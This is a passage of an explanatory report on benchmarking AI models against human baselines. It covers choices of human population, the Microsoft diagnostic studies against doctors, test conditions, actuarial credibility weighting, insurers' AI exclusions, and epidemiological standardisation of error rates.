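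To test the extrapolation, Romero and colleagues gave five language models the success rate of one subgroup, such as younger participants or those from one country, and asked them to predict the rate among everyone who took the test. On ICAR, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, and their correlation with the true rates was above 0.92. On TIMSS, the average error was 12 to 16 points and the correlation was about 0.5 to 0.7.

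The TIMSS result is a serious objection to this step. The subgroups' unadjusted rates had a correlation of about 0.83 with the full results, and using language models to adjust them made the ranking of questions less accurate. The models did help on ICAR, where the unadjusted rates were off by about 7 points.

The validation was also easier than the real task. Each subgroup was part of the group whose results the models had to predict, and everyone in that group had taken the test. Extrapolating to the world means predicting the scores of people who never took it, including adults who left school as children, and there are no records to check those predictions against. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that errors on TIMSS grew with cultural distance and that language models have Western biases. They expect better models to close the gap. The models they tested date from 2025, so newer ones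 may well do better, but only new human data could confirm that.

Small errors also matter more at the top of the scale. An error of three percentage points hardly affects a question that half the world could answer. But if the true share is 1% and the estimate is 4%, the question is placed 0.6 of a level too low. The scale is therefore least certain for rare abilities, where a logarithmic scale is most useful.

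Even a perfect baseline for the world population would serve only some purposes. It could show how unusual a model's reasoning is among human beings, which is useful for tracking progress. But the world population's success rate on US tax questions wouldn't help someone choose between a model and a tax preparer.

### Adults with a secondary education

Google DeepMind's researchers chose a narrower population in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes a way to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term for AI that is both highly capable and highly general. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social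 cognition, combine several of these.

An AI system would attempt a broad set of unpublished tasks for each faculty, and an independent party would audit the results. A large sample of people would do the same tasks with the same instructions, response format and tools. Researchers would then calculate the percentage of these people that the system outperformed on each faculty. In the resulting profile, a system might outperform 95% of people on memory but only 30% on social cognition.

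The sample would be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to a US high-school diploma. Burnell and colleagues want to cover a wide range of human ability, but they also want to predict performance in real situations, which often require knowledge that people gain as adults or through formal education.

This restriction is reasonable, though it affects every percentile. Suppose that 40% of adults in a country have less schooling than the threshold, and that a system outperforms all of them on a reasoning test. If it also outperforms half of the more educated adults, it is at the 50th percentile of the proposed sample and the 70th percentile of all adults. A headline could accurately describe it as either "average" or better than 70% of adults.

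Burnell and colleagues describe a system that scores above the median on all ten faculties in the profile as matching at least 50% of the sample, which is easy to misread. The system matches at least half of the people on each faculty, but they are not the same people for every faculty. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would fall below the median on all ten, and everyone else would beat a median-level system on at least one. Abilities tend to go together, so the real share would be higher, but still far below half.

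Burnell and colleagues set their highest mark at the 99th percentile for every faculty. They considered requiring the system to match the sample's top score instead, but the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. Their framework is meant to diagnose a system's strengths and weaknesses, and they caution that it cannot replace tests of the work the system will do. A percentile, for example, does not show how much differences in performance matter. On a task where nearly everyone makes one or two errors in 100 attempts, one extra error could move a system from the top of the distribution to the bottom.

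### Doctors and a diagnostic system

Two versions of a Microsoft study show how the choice of people and conditions can affect a comparison. Microsoft built MAI-DxO, a system in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors: one proposes diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading theory, one watches costs and one checks the work. 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a simulated patient with repeated falls, weak legs and bleeding gums. The language model GPT-5, on its own, focused on a nerve disorder and missed the correct diagnosis, scurvy. The panel reached it by connecting the symptoms with the patient's stomach surgery and lack of fruit.

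Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) described the first version in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulations. Each began with a two- or three-sentence summary, after which the doctor or AI system could ask questions and order tests. A separate language model held the case file and revealed only what the participant requested, and another marked the final diagnosis.

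The human comparison group was 21 doctors from the US and UK with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They attempted the 56 newest cases without search engines, AI tools or other online medical sources, and were right 19.9% of the time. MAI-DxO reached 85.5% at its most accurate setting.

In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected that doctors normally have textbooks, colleagues and feedback, and that 21 generalists were too few for broad conclusions. The first objection is stronger, because the doctors had to rely on memory. A larger group of similar doctors working under the same rules would hardly have caught up with the AI, since the best of the 21 was right only 41% of the time. Even that score probably includes some luck. If all 21 had a true accuracy of 20% and attempted 36 cases each, chance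 alone would typically put the highest scorer at about 33%.

The second version, published in *Science* in October 2026, partly met it. The generalists could use textbooks and the internet, according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reported that the system was right on 83% of the very hard cases and doctors with reference materials on 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. In May, Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reported on a separate study that found a smaller gap in emergency medicine. An OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians.

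| Comparison | AI accuracy | Doctors' accuracy | Relative rate of wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases, no references (2025) | 85.5% | 19.9% | 0.18 |
| Very hard cases, with references (2026) | 83% | 36% | 0.27 |
| More typical emergency cases (2026) | 80% | 47% | 0.38 |
| Emergency cases, OpenAI model (2026) | 67% | 55% | 0.73 |

The AI systems did better in every row, but their advantage varied about fourfold. Between the two versions of the Microsoft study, the system's accuracy on the hard cases barely changed while the doctors' nearly doubled. Access to references may explain much of that improvement, but other things may also have changed between the versions, and comparing them is not a controlled experiment.

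Specialists would probably narrow the gap further. Nori and colleagues accepted that generalists might refer such complex cases, and that it is unrealistic to expect one doctor to master them all. Suppose the generalists in the 2026 study had referred 80% of the hard cases to the right specialist, who diagnosed 70% of them correctly, and had correctly diagnosed 36% of the rest themselves. Overall accuracy would have been 63%, and the system's relative rate would have been 0.46 instead of 0.27. These referral figures are invented, and testing them would mean giving specialists the same simulated cases.

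Teams are harder to assess. If five doctors each had an independent 36% chance of thinking of the right disease, at least one would do so in 89% of cases. That is an upper limit, since doctors tend to miss the same cases and the team would still have to recognise the right suggestion. Hospital records can't show how often teams succeed either. The published cases are all ones that someone eventually solved, so the original hospital teams would appear almost perfect because their failures are left out.

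Nori and colleagues ask whether such systems should be compared with an individual doctor or a whole hospital team. For a patient with access to a large hospital, the right comparison is the team. A patient in a remote clinic may have only one generalist, and then the 36% or 47% figure better reflects the patient's real alternative. The system's internal panel does not by itself make a comparison with one doctor unfair, because Nori and colleagues estimate that the computing costs around 15 cents per case, which would not pay for a second doctor's time.

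*Performance of Claude 3.5 Sonnet Compared to Human Readers* (Litwin and Parente, 2026) tested an older Anthropic model against visitors to the journal's website on 20 multiple-choice cases. The model was right about half the time, significantly more often than the readers, whose accuracy ranged from 9% to 63% depending on the case. Over repeated attempts, the model was always right on nine cases and always wrong on ten. Some readers chose the correct answer even on those ten, although a few may have guessed. A second opinion from a person can therefore correct an error that asking the same model again would not.

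All the results for Microsoft's diagnostic tool come from simulations, not consultations with real patients (International Business Times UK, *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, 2026). Microsoft next plans to test the tool at a Boston hospital, where it will help decide which patients in the emergency waiting room need care most urgently. Nurses usually do that work, so the tool should be compared with nurses in that test.

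### Time, tools, pay and practice

The same person can produce very different scores under different test conditions. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this for questions about images. It first examined 101 reports that introduced tests for vision-language models, which take both images and text. Of these, 49 gave a human baseline. Only one stated a time limit for its human participants, and only one stated the screen resolution. Twenty-eight gave a human score without stating how many people had produced it.

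Kang and colleagues then ran an experiment with 960 questions from ten existing tests. Participants saw each image either for 80 milliseconds, which is generally too short to move the eyes, or for as long as they liked. They read the question either before and after the image or only after it. In the main online study, accuracy was 66.9% when participants saw the image briefly and read the question only afterward, and 81.0% when they had unlimited viewing time and also read the question beforehand. On one of the ten tests, the gap was 24 points.

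Of the 20 models in the study, 13 beat people who had only a glimpse, but only 6 beat people who knew what to look for and could take their time. A model with an error rate of 25% would have a relative rate of about 0.76 against the first group and 1.3 against the second.

Kang and colleagues recommend the second condition as the standard because it best matches how researchers test models, but they do not regard it as the limit of human ability. On V\*, a test of finding small details in large images, their participants scored 60.6% at best, while the test's creators had reported a human score of about 99%. Some details may have been invisible on a fixed-size screen. The recommended protocol therefore either lets people zoom in on such images or labels their score as limited by the display.

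People can still be under time pressure when a study sets no time limit. Nori and colleagues set no limit but asked the doctors to complete as many cases as possible during the study period. The doctors spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case, far less than a hospital would spend on a patient with an unexplained illness.

Testing people and a model under "the same conditions" can mean giving both identical tools or letting each work as they normally would. Identical tools are appropriate for measuring capability, but they are hard to arrange. For example, a ban on textbooks does not affect a model that learned medical facts in training. Burnell and colleagues would test an AI system together with its built-in tools, though they concede that this resembles calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator. Normal working conditions are better for decisions about using a model.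 Nori and colleagues departed from them because the journal's cases are online and a search could have turned up the answer.

Budgets can count as a condition too. The doctors in the 2025 study spent an average of $2,963 per case on simulated visits and tests, while MAI-DxO spent $7,184 at its most accurate setting. Part of its advantage might have come from ordering more tests. But at a cheaper setting, it spent about $2,400 per case and was still right 79.9% of the time, which removes most of this concern.

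Pay affects how hard people try. For *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (2025), Ying, Collins and colleagues paid 117 online participants $15 an hour to answer questions from nine tests of social and everyday reasoning. An hourly rate doesn't reward accuracy, whereas a tax preparer who makes mistakes may lose clients or face a penalty. Researchers could pay a bonus for correct answers if they want to know what people are capable of, but they should match the incentives of the actual job as closely as possible if they want to know how people usually perform.

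Low human scores can have causes other than low effort. On average, Ying and colleagues' participants agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether remarks were supportive, they agreed only 45% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Carelessness would pull a score towards 50%, not below it, so the official answers may be wrong. One remark, "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art", was labelled "unsupportive", but participants rated its supportiveness 69 out of 100 on average. On questions like this, a model could match every label and still disagree with most people.

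Researchers also have to decide whether to exclude inattentive participants. Kang and colleagues excluded people who failed more than two of eight attention checks. This makes sense when measuring what people can see, but it removes lapses that are part of ordinary work. Comparing self-driving cars only with attentive drivers raises the same issue. If tired or distracted workers would otherwise do the job, their errors should count in the human error rate.

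Unequal practice can favour either side. Nori and colleagues developed MAI-DxO on 248 of the journal's cases before testing it on the 56 newest. Keeping those 56 hidden guarded against memorised answers, but the designers still had a long time to adapt the system to the format. The doctors never learned whether their diagnoses were right, so they could not improve from one case to the next. Giving the doctors a few practice cases with answers would have reduced this difference. But the doctors also brought years of clinical experience, which should stay in the comparison because patients benefit from it.

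### Reporting the human baseline

Readers can judge these choices only if the researchers disclose them. In STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues set three requirements for a report that includes a human baseline:

- describe the people in the sample and how the researchers recruited them;
- give statistics on their performance and explain how their test differed from the AI's;
- describe how the researchers elicited that performance.

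A report without a human baseline has to explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, and provide and justify another point of comparison. Using another comparison would suit activities that no person has done, such as reading every message in a large company.

McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to assess how well a report describes a test, not whether the test was good. Nori and colleagues' account of their doctors would do well on most of these points, since it covers the doctors' experience and accuracy, the rules they worked under and the ban on outside resources. Generalists working from memory were still not a good stand-in for a hospital, but Carvalho and colleagues could identify the problem because the account disclosed these details.

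## How actuaries decide whether to split or pool small classes

The groups that best match a piece of work are often small, like the 19 tax preparers in GAO's undercover test or the 21 doctors in Microsoft's first diagnostic study. Broader groups have more records but match the work less closely. Actuaries, who estimate risks for insurers and pension funds, have studied this trade-off for more than a century. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 25* (2013), which guides US actuaries on it, traces the literature to a 1914 paper by Albert Mowbray on how large an employer's payroll must be to yield a dependable premium. Actuaries often take a weighted average of the narrow record and the broad one instead of choosing between them. Credibility theory is the study of how to set the weights.

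### Weighting a small record against a large one

The basic formula is

estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × class rate

where Z is the credibility weight, the share of the estimate that rests on the small group's own record. A common formula for the weight is Z = n/(n + k), where n is the size of the group's own record and k is a constant. The formula follows from comparing two sources of error.

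1. The group's own rate may be wrong because of luck. If the result of a single task has variance s², the rate over n tasks has variance s²/n, which shrinks as the record grows.
2. The class rate may be wrong for this group because members of the class really do differ. If their true rates have variance t², that error remains however many records the class contains.
3. The weighted average is most accurate when each rate counts in inverse proportion to its variance. The own rate then gets a weight proportional to n/s² and the class rate a weight proportional to 1/t², so Z = n/(n + s²/t²).

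The constant k is therefore s²/t², the variance due to luck in a single task divided by the real variance within the class. It is large when members of the class are similar and small when they differ widely. When the number of tasks equals k, the two rates get equal weight.

Suppose a tax firm made serious errors on 12 of 400 returns, or 3%. The rate for all similar firms is 1.5%, and k is 1,200. Then Z = 400/(400 + 1,200) = 0.25, and the estimate is 0.25 × 3% + 0.75 × 1.5% = 1.875%. Adding 1,200 imaginary returns with a 1.5% error rate to the firm's record gives the same estimate, because the record would then have 12 + 18 = 30 errors in 1,600 returns.

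The estimate depends heavily on k. At an error rate of 1.5%, s² is about 0.0148, so a k of 1,200 implies that the firms' true rates have a standard deviation of only 0.35 percentage points. Most would lie between 0.8% and 2.2%. If the standard deviation were one percentage point, k would be about 148, Z would be 0.73 and the estimate would rise to 2.6%.

The lower estimate can be reasonable even if the firm's excess errors are statistically significant. A firm with a true error rate of 1.5% would average 6 errors in 400 returns and would make 12 or more only about 2% of the time. But if firms' true rates hardly differ, a true rate of 3% would be even less common, so bad luck probably explains much of the excess. The actuary should still check whether k is right and whether the firm belongs in that class.

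An older method, limited fluctuation credibility, starts with the number of claims that would make a record reliable enough to use alone. A record needs about 1,082 claims for a 90% chance that the observed number falls within 5% of the expected number. A smaller record gets a weight equal to the square root of its share of that standard, so the firm's 12 errors have a weight of about 0.11. If the tolerance is 20%, the standard falls to 68 claims and the weight rises to 0.42. This rule is easy to apply, but it ignores differences among the firms in the class, which are the main reason to hesitate before pooling them. The Actuarial Standards Board accepts both methods and, in some situations, allows actuaries to set the weight by judgement.

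### When the record contains no errors

A group with no recorded errors has an observed error rate of zero, but its true rate is probably higher. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of completing *n* tasks without an error is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is close to e<sup>−*np*</sup> when *p* is small. That chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is about 3/*n*.

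For 400 tasks without an error, the bound is 0.75%. For GAO's 19 preparers, none of whom wrongly claimed the child-care credit, it is about 16%, or 15% if calculated exactly. To show that a model causes a certain harm less than once in a million tasks, an evaluator needs about 3 million tasks without that harm.

The bound uses only the group's own record, so it can conflict with a credibility estimate. With no errors in 400 tasks, a class rate of 1.5% and a k of 1,200, the credibility estimate is 1.125%, well above the 0.75% bound. If the true rate were 1.125%, a run of 400 tasks would be error-free only about 1% of the time. When the two figures conflict like this, the class may be a poor match for the group.

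The tasks also have to be independent. Running the older Claude model again on the nine diagnostic cases it always got right would have added more correct answers but little new evidence.

### What makes a good risk class

Credibility theory assumes that the classes are already defined. US actuaries define them under a separate standard, the Actuarial Standards Board's *Risk Classification (for All Practice Areas)* (2005), known as ASOP 12. Under this standard, actuaries use their judgment to balance the similarity of a class's members against the size of the class, and they may define classes differently for different purposes.

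The characteristics that define a class should be related to the outcome and hard to manipulate. For example, the standard treats "vision corrected to no better than 20/100" as objective, but not "blindness". In an AI developer's records, "return reporting self-employment income" is likewise a better category than "complex tax question".

Classes that are too broad can also change who buys the insurance. Suppose an insurer covers 100 firms that use AI to write client letters. Half have an employee check every letter, and each of these firms costs the insurer $2,000 a year in claims. The other half send letters unchecked and cost $10,000 each. A flat premium of $6,000 covers the total, but the careful firms pay three times what their claims cost. If they leave, the insurer loses $4,000 a year on each remaining firm. Actuaries call this adverse selection. The standard cites the failure of nineteenth-century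 assessment societies, which sold life insurance at rates that disregarded age.

Actuaries are expected to estimate the effects of adverse selection where practical, and to test whether the whole scheme can survive in the long run. They may use different classes for that test than for setting prices. For example, an insurer that charges men and women the same could test its finances by calculating the costs for each sex separately. Similarly, an analyst who pools tax questions in English and Spanish could check whether the model's error rate is much higher in one language.

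Actuaries do not have to show that a characteristic causes the outcome. A proposed revision, the Actuarial Standards Board's *Risk Classification (for All Practice Areas)* (2024), would require a rational explanation that the link is not "obscure, irrelevant, or arbitrary", but not proof of cause. (The board's *Ongoing Exposure Drafts* still listed the revision as a draft in June 2026.) A correlation is enough to set a premium, but not to decide whether replacing people with a model would reduce errors, because the model and the people may have handled different cases.

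### Why newly insured people live longer

Life insurers commonly ask applicants about their health and require some to take a medical examination. Those who pass are healthier on average than other people their age, so fewer of them die in the first years of the policy. This advantage fades as some of them develop new illnesses.

Actuaries allow for this with select mortality tables, which give death rates by age and by time since the person was accepted for insurance. After a set number of years, known as the select period, the rates depend on age alone. The following figures are invented but show the typical pattern.

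| Group of 45-year-olds | Deaths per 1,000 in the next year |
|---|---|
| Insured this year | 0.6 |
| Insured five years ago | 1.1 |
| Insured twenty years ago | 1.6 |
| General population | 2.8 |

The newly insured die at 0.21 times the rate of the general population. A reader who ignores the screening could mistake this difference for an effect of buying life insurance.

A company's first trial of an AI model can mislead in the same way. Staff may give the model only simple returns and check its work closely. Its error rate will then probably rise as the company gives it harder returns and checks its work less thoroughly. An analyst should compare the trial with the staff's record on returns that passed the same screening. The analyst should also report the model's errors by time since deployment, because pooling the first month with the twelfth would hide the change.

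### Applying these methods to an AI model

Suppose the 12 errors in 400 returns came from a model and the class rate of 1.5% came from human preparers. The model's observed error rate is 2.0 times the human rate, but the credibility estimate of 1.875% lowers this to 1.25 times. The formula gives the human rate three-quarters of the weight, so it makes any new model look similar to people, whether it is better or worse. The k of 1,200 is also unsuitable because it describes how much human firms differ from one another, not how much a model may differ from all of them.

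Under the credibility standard, actuaries should combine a small record with a larger body of data only if the two have similar characteristics or the larger one can be adjusted for the differences. Earlier versions of the model, similar models, or the same model on closely related tasks would be a better class than human records for estimating the model's rate. Human records should be used to estimate the human rate, and there it makes sense to pool a small group of preparers with a larger one.

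Even earlier versions are an imperfect class, because a developer may release a new model within months, as OpenAI did after GPT-5.5. A model can complete many tasks in that time, but n should include only tasks whose outcomes someone has verified. With a k of 1,200, a credibility weight of 0.9 requires 10,800 verified tasks. A model might prepare that many tax returns in a day, but an audit may not reveal the errors until after the developer has retired the model.

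The old version's record is still useful if k reflects how much error rates change between versions. Developers could estimate this change by running successive versions on the same tasks. They should estimate it separately for each activity, since an update that improves a model's contracts could make its tax advice worse.

A model's record can also become outdated even if the model doesn't change. *Insuring AI* (Prosiegel 2023), a presentation by an underwriter at the German reinsurer Munich Re, distinguishes two causes. In covariate shift, the inputs change, as when a model tested on wage earners' tax returns starts receiving returns from the self-employed. In concept drift, the right answer to the same input changes, which could happen when Congress amends the tax code. Munich Re's reviews therefore examine how a model's performance varies over time and between subsets of cases.

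Shared faults are a more serious problem. The formula for Z assumes that errors are independent, as deaths from most causes nearly are. But Chubb, an insurer, warns customers in its guide to AI that errors can replicate across transactions, so losses may become more correlated. If one mistake about a tax rule affects 10,000 returns, they provide far less information than 10,000 independent returns. A long record can then give false confidence, particularly about faults that have not yet appeared.

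### How insurers have priced AI risk

Some insurers sell cover for a model's performance. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, Munich Re has done so since 2018, estimates the risk from past performance data, and charges a premium that depends on the model's quality and how stable its performance is. The document gives no premium rates. Data Science Conversations, a podcast that discussed the company's work, lists limited historical data among the main difficulties in pricing.

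Prosiegel describes the product as insurance against errors above the expected number, so the estimate of that number is crucial. Suppose a developer guarantees that its model will make no more than 20 errors in the next 1,000 tasks, and an insurer agrees to pay if it makes more. The insurer can estimate the expected number from any of the three rates in the earlier example.

| Rate used | Expected errors | Chance of paying |
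|---|---|---|
| Class rate, 1.5% | 15 | 8% |
| Credibility estimate, 1.875% | 19 | 33% |
| Own rate, 3% | 30 | 96% |

The insurer would hardly sell the policy if it relied on the model's own record, but might sell it cheaply if it relied on the class rate. (The calculation treats each rate as certain and the errors as independent, so the real risk is harder to price.)

Some policies compare the model directly with people. For *aiSelf*, its product for companies that run their own AI, Munich Re gives the example of a bank that replaces its property valuers with a model. Munich Re covers the loss if the model makes a mistake "that a human valuer would not have made". This test compares the model with a valuer on each property, so it can give a very different result from comparing error rates. Suppose the model overvalues 30 properties in 1,000 and human valuers would have overvalued 20. If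 the valuers would have made all 20 mistakes on the same properties as the model, the policy covers 10 mistakes. If there is no overlap, it covers all 30, even though the model avoided 20 mistakes that people would have made. The insurer also has to decide which hypothetical valuer to compare the model with, since competent valuers may disagree about a price.

Insurers can avoid these questions by using a fixed target. The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* describes cover of up to €15 million from Mosaic Insurance and Munich Re that pays when a system misses an accuracy target agreed in advance. Such a policy is easier to administer, but a payout shows only that the model missed its target, and people might have missed it too.

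### Why other insurers exclude it

Many existing business insurance policies don't mention AI, so they may cover its mistakes by default, which the industry calls silent cover. Insurers based the premiums for these policies on claims from businesses that mostly relied on people, so silent cover in effect pools AI with human work without anyone having decided that the two belong together.

US insurers have begun to end this arrangement. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for the industry, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Under the broadest, general liability policies no longer cover bodily injury, property damage, or personal and advertising injury caused by generative AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the forms, argued that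 without exclusions some insurers might refuse to cover a business at all.

These exclusions apply to general liability policies, which are not a tax firm's main protection against claims over bad professional advice. An exclusion that the insurer Berkley introduced in 2025 matters more to such a firm because it applies to professional liability policies, among others. It excludes claims arising from the use or development of AI. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reported that AIG told Illinois regulators that generative AI was a wide-ranging technology and that claims would probably increase.

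State regulators have raised few objections to generative AI exclusions so far. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the insurance agents' trade association Big “I”, summarises an analysis of policy forms that insurers filed between January 1 and April 21. Regulators had approved just over 41% of the generative AI exclusions and rejected less than 1%, for reasons that included overly broad wording and missing definitions of generative AI. Seven insurers accounted for more than 60% of the filings. The filings show what insurers want to be able to exclude, but an insurer may never use a form it has filed. In Britain, some insurers are adding explicit cover instead, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

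An insurer's decision to exclude a model is not good evidence that the model performs worse than people. An insurer could believe that a model makes half as many mistakes as human staff and still refuse to cover it, because the mistakes might all happen at once. In Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss caused by one company's AI agent, but not a failure that produced a thousand losses at once. Chubb accordingly agreed to cover some AI incidents but excluded those that could be widespread.

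Developers face the same limit. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop for such losses, modelled on the Price-Anderson system for nuclear accidents.

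## How epidemiologists adjust for a different mix of cases

A credibility weight helps when a class has too few cases, but not when it has plenty of cases and a different task mix, meaning different shares of easy, hard, safe and risky tasks. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they compare death rates in a retirement town and a university town. A larger share of residents die each year in the retirement town, even if it is the healthier place to live at every age.

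Suppose an AI model makes errors on 1% of routine tasks and 10% of hard ones, while people make errors on 2% and 12%. The model is better at both kinds of task. But 40% of the model's tasks are hard, compared with 10% of the people's.

| | Errors on routine tasks | Errors on hard tasks | Share of tasks that are hard | Crude error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1% | 10% | 40% | 4.6% |
| People | 2% | 12% | 10% | 3.0% |

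The crude rate is all errors divided by all tasks, and the model's is about 1.5 times that of people. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson's 1951 paper, although Karl Pearson and George Yule had described it about fifty years earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives an example from early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Italy's patients were older than China's, so Italy had a higher overall fatality rate among known cases, even though the rate was higher in China within every age group.

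A reversal can occur only if the kind of task affects the error rate and the two groups handle different shares of each kind. The two groups' ranges of error rates must also overlap. If the model made errors on fewer than 2% of hard tasks, its highest error rate would be below the people's lowest, and no task mix could make its crude rate higher than theirs. The encyclopedia cites simulations suggesting that reversals occur at most about 3% of the time, but that figure assumes randomly generated data. Companies choose which tasks to give a model, so the mixes may differ far more than they would by chance.

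### Direct and indirect standardisation

Standardisation removes the effect of the mix by applying both sets of error rates to the same tasks. In each case the calculation is

ratio = Σ (number of tasks × model's error rate) ÷ Σ (number of tasks × people's error rate)

where the sums run over the kinds of task. The two methods differ in whose tasks they use.

Direct standardisation applies the model's error rates to a standard mix of tasks, which here is the mix that people handle. Of 1,000 such tasks, 900 are routine and 100 are hard. The model would make 9 + 10 = 19 errors on them, and people make 18 + 12 = 30. The ratio of the model's errors to people's is 0.63.

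Indirect standardisation uses the model's own mix, so 600 of 1,000 tasks are routine and 400 are hard. The model made 6 + 40 = 46 errors. At the people's error rates, it would have made 12 + 48 = 60. Dividing 46 by 60 gives 0.77, the observed-to-expected ratio. When the events are deaths, epidemiologists call it the standardised mortality ratio, or SMR.

Both ratios correctly show that the model makes fewer errors than people. They differ because it makes half as many on routine tasks but five-sixths as many on hard ones. Routine tasks account for 18 of the 30 expected errors on the people's mix, which pulls the ratio towards 0.5, while hard tasks account for 48 of the 60 on the model's mix, which pulls it towards 0.83.

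The indirect method needs less data. An analyst has to know how many tasks of each kind the model handled, but needs only its total number of errors, not the number for each kind of task. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Standardized Mortality Ratio* shows the calculation for lung cancer among men in Scranton. From 1975 to 1985, the disease killed 481 of them. Applying the state's death rates to the number of men in each age group gave about 431 expected deaths, for a ratio of 1.12.

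Indirect standardisation is also more stable than direct standardisation when some kinds of case are rare. Breslow and Day (1987), in *Rates and Rate Standardization*, describe a hypothetical group of about 13,000 people with only one member over 85. The directly standardised ratio is 1.24 if that person dies and 0.78 if they survive, while the indirect ratio is 0.91 or 0.87. Direct standardisation would be unstable in the same way for a model that has handled just one task of a kind that people do often.

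With enough data, the direct method works well. *The Convention Gap* (2026) compared how people played a cooperative card game with three AI partners. People faced different situations with each partner, so the researchers reweighted the plays to a common mix. One difference between two of the partners shrank from 3.9 percentage points to 0.5, but both still differed from the third by about 17 points. The adjustment could use only situations that arose with all three partners, but these covered more than 99% of the plays.

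### Why observed-to-expected ratios cannot rank models

Suppose accountants and the general public use the same model, but 40% of the accountants' tasks are hard, compared with 10% of the public's. The model's observed-to-expected ratio is 0.77 with the accountants and 0.63 with the public. Someone who saw only these ratios might conclude that the public had the better model.

A worse model can even have a better ratio. Suppose a second model is slightly worse than the first on both kinds of task, making errors on 1.1% of routine tasks and 10.5% of hard ones. If only the public uses it, it makes 20.4 errors per 1,000 tasks when 30 are expected. Its ratio is then 0.68, which looks better than the first model's 0.77 when the accountants use it.

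Yule warned in 1934 that indirect standardisation "is only safe for the comparison of single pairs of populations". In *Can we trust the standardized mortality ratio?*, Roessler, Schmitt and Schoffer (2021) made this objection more precise by testing the standardised mortality ratio (SMR) against five properties that a fair measure of hospital mortality should have, such as never ranking one hospital as worse than another if its death rates are lower for every kind of patient. The SMR had only two of the five, and none when the expected rates came from the same hospitals that were being judged. Under Pennsylvania's guidance, analysts should also not use SMRs to compare different areas.

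Hospital league tables nevertheless use standardized mortality ratios, where 100 means as many deaths as expected. In *Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio*, Pouw, Peelen and colleagues (2013) constructed an example of two hospitals with the same death rates for both urgent and non-urgent patients. One scores 136 and the other 61, only because they admit different shares of urgent patients.

They then checked how much this mattered in 61 real Dutch hospitals, each of which was rated better than expected, as expected or worse than expected. Giving every hospital the average share of urgent patients changed none of these ratings. Giving them the average mix of other illnesses changed eight, and one hospital fell from 23rd place to 57th when its score rose from 95 to 123.

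The Dutch results suggest that the problem is usually modest among institutions that do similar work, but there is less reason for confidence with general-purpose models. The two methods diverge when the task mixes differ and the relative rate also varies between kinds of task, and both are likely here. Users of different products ask for very different things, and *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems as failing at some things that people find easy while succeeding at others that people find hard.

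An observed-to-expected ratio is still a sound way to compare one model with people on the work the model did. To rank several models, an analyst should apply each model's error rates to one fixed mix. According to *Comparison of "risk-adjusted" hospital outcomes*, indirectly standardised results can be compared directly only where the institutions' case mixes overlap reasonably well. By the same reasoning, the ratios of two models that serve similar users could be compared directly.

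### When errors change the exposure

The standard calculation of the expected number of deaths in an SMR multiplies the reference rates by the years that the group actually lived. Richardson, Keil and colleagues (2017) show in *Observed and Expected Mortality in Cohort Studies* that the result usually differs from the number of deaths that would have occurred without the hazard, even when the reference rates are exactly right. People often treat the two as the same. Without a hazard that kills people, the group would have lived more years in total, and more of its members would have died of other causes during the study.

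The problem can arise with AI if users give up on a model after a bad experience. Suppose 1,000 people each plan to ask 100 questions in a year but stop after the first serious error. The model makes a serious error on 2% of questions, and the human service it replaced made one on 1%.

1. With the model, 867 users encounter an error. Because many of them stop early, the group asks only about 43,400 questions.
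2. The standard calculation applies the human rate of 1% to those questions. It gives 434 expected errors and a ratio of 2.0.
3. With the human service, fewer users would have stopped early. They would have asked about 63,400 questions, and 634 of them would have encountered an error. The ratio of 867 to 634 is 1.37.

The model makes errors twice as often per question, so the relative rate of 2.0 is correct. But it causes only 233 additional users to encounter an error, not the 433 obtained by subtracting 434 from 867. Richardson and colleagues recommend calculating the expected number from the exposure that would have occurred at the reference rates. This requires no more data than the usual method, but the study must have a definite end date.

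They applied both calculations to 3,254 white men who had worked in uranium mines on the Colorado Plateau. The study followed the men from 1960 to 2005.

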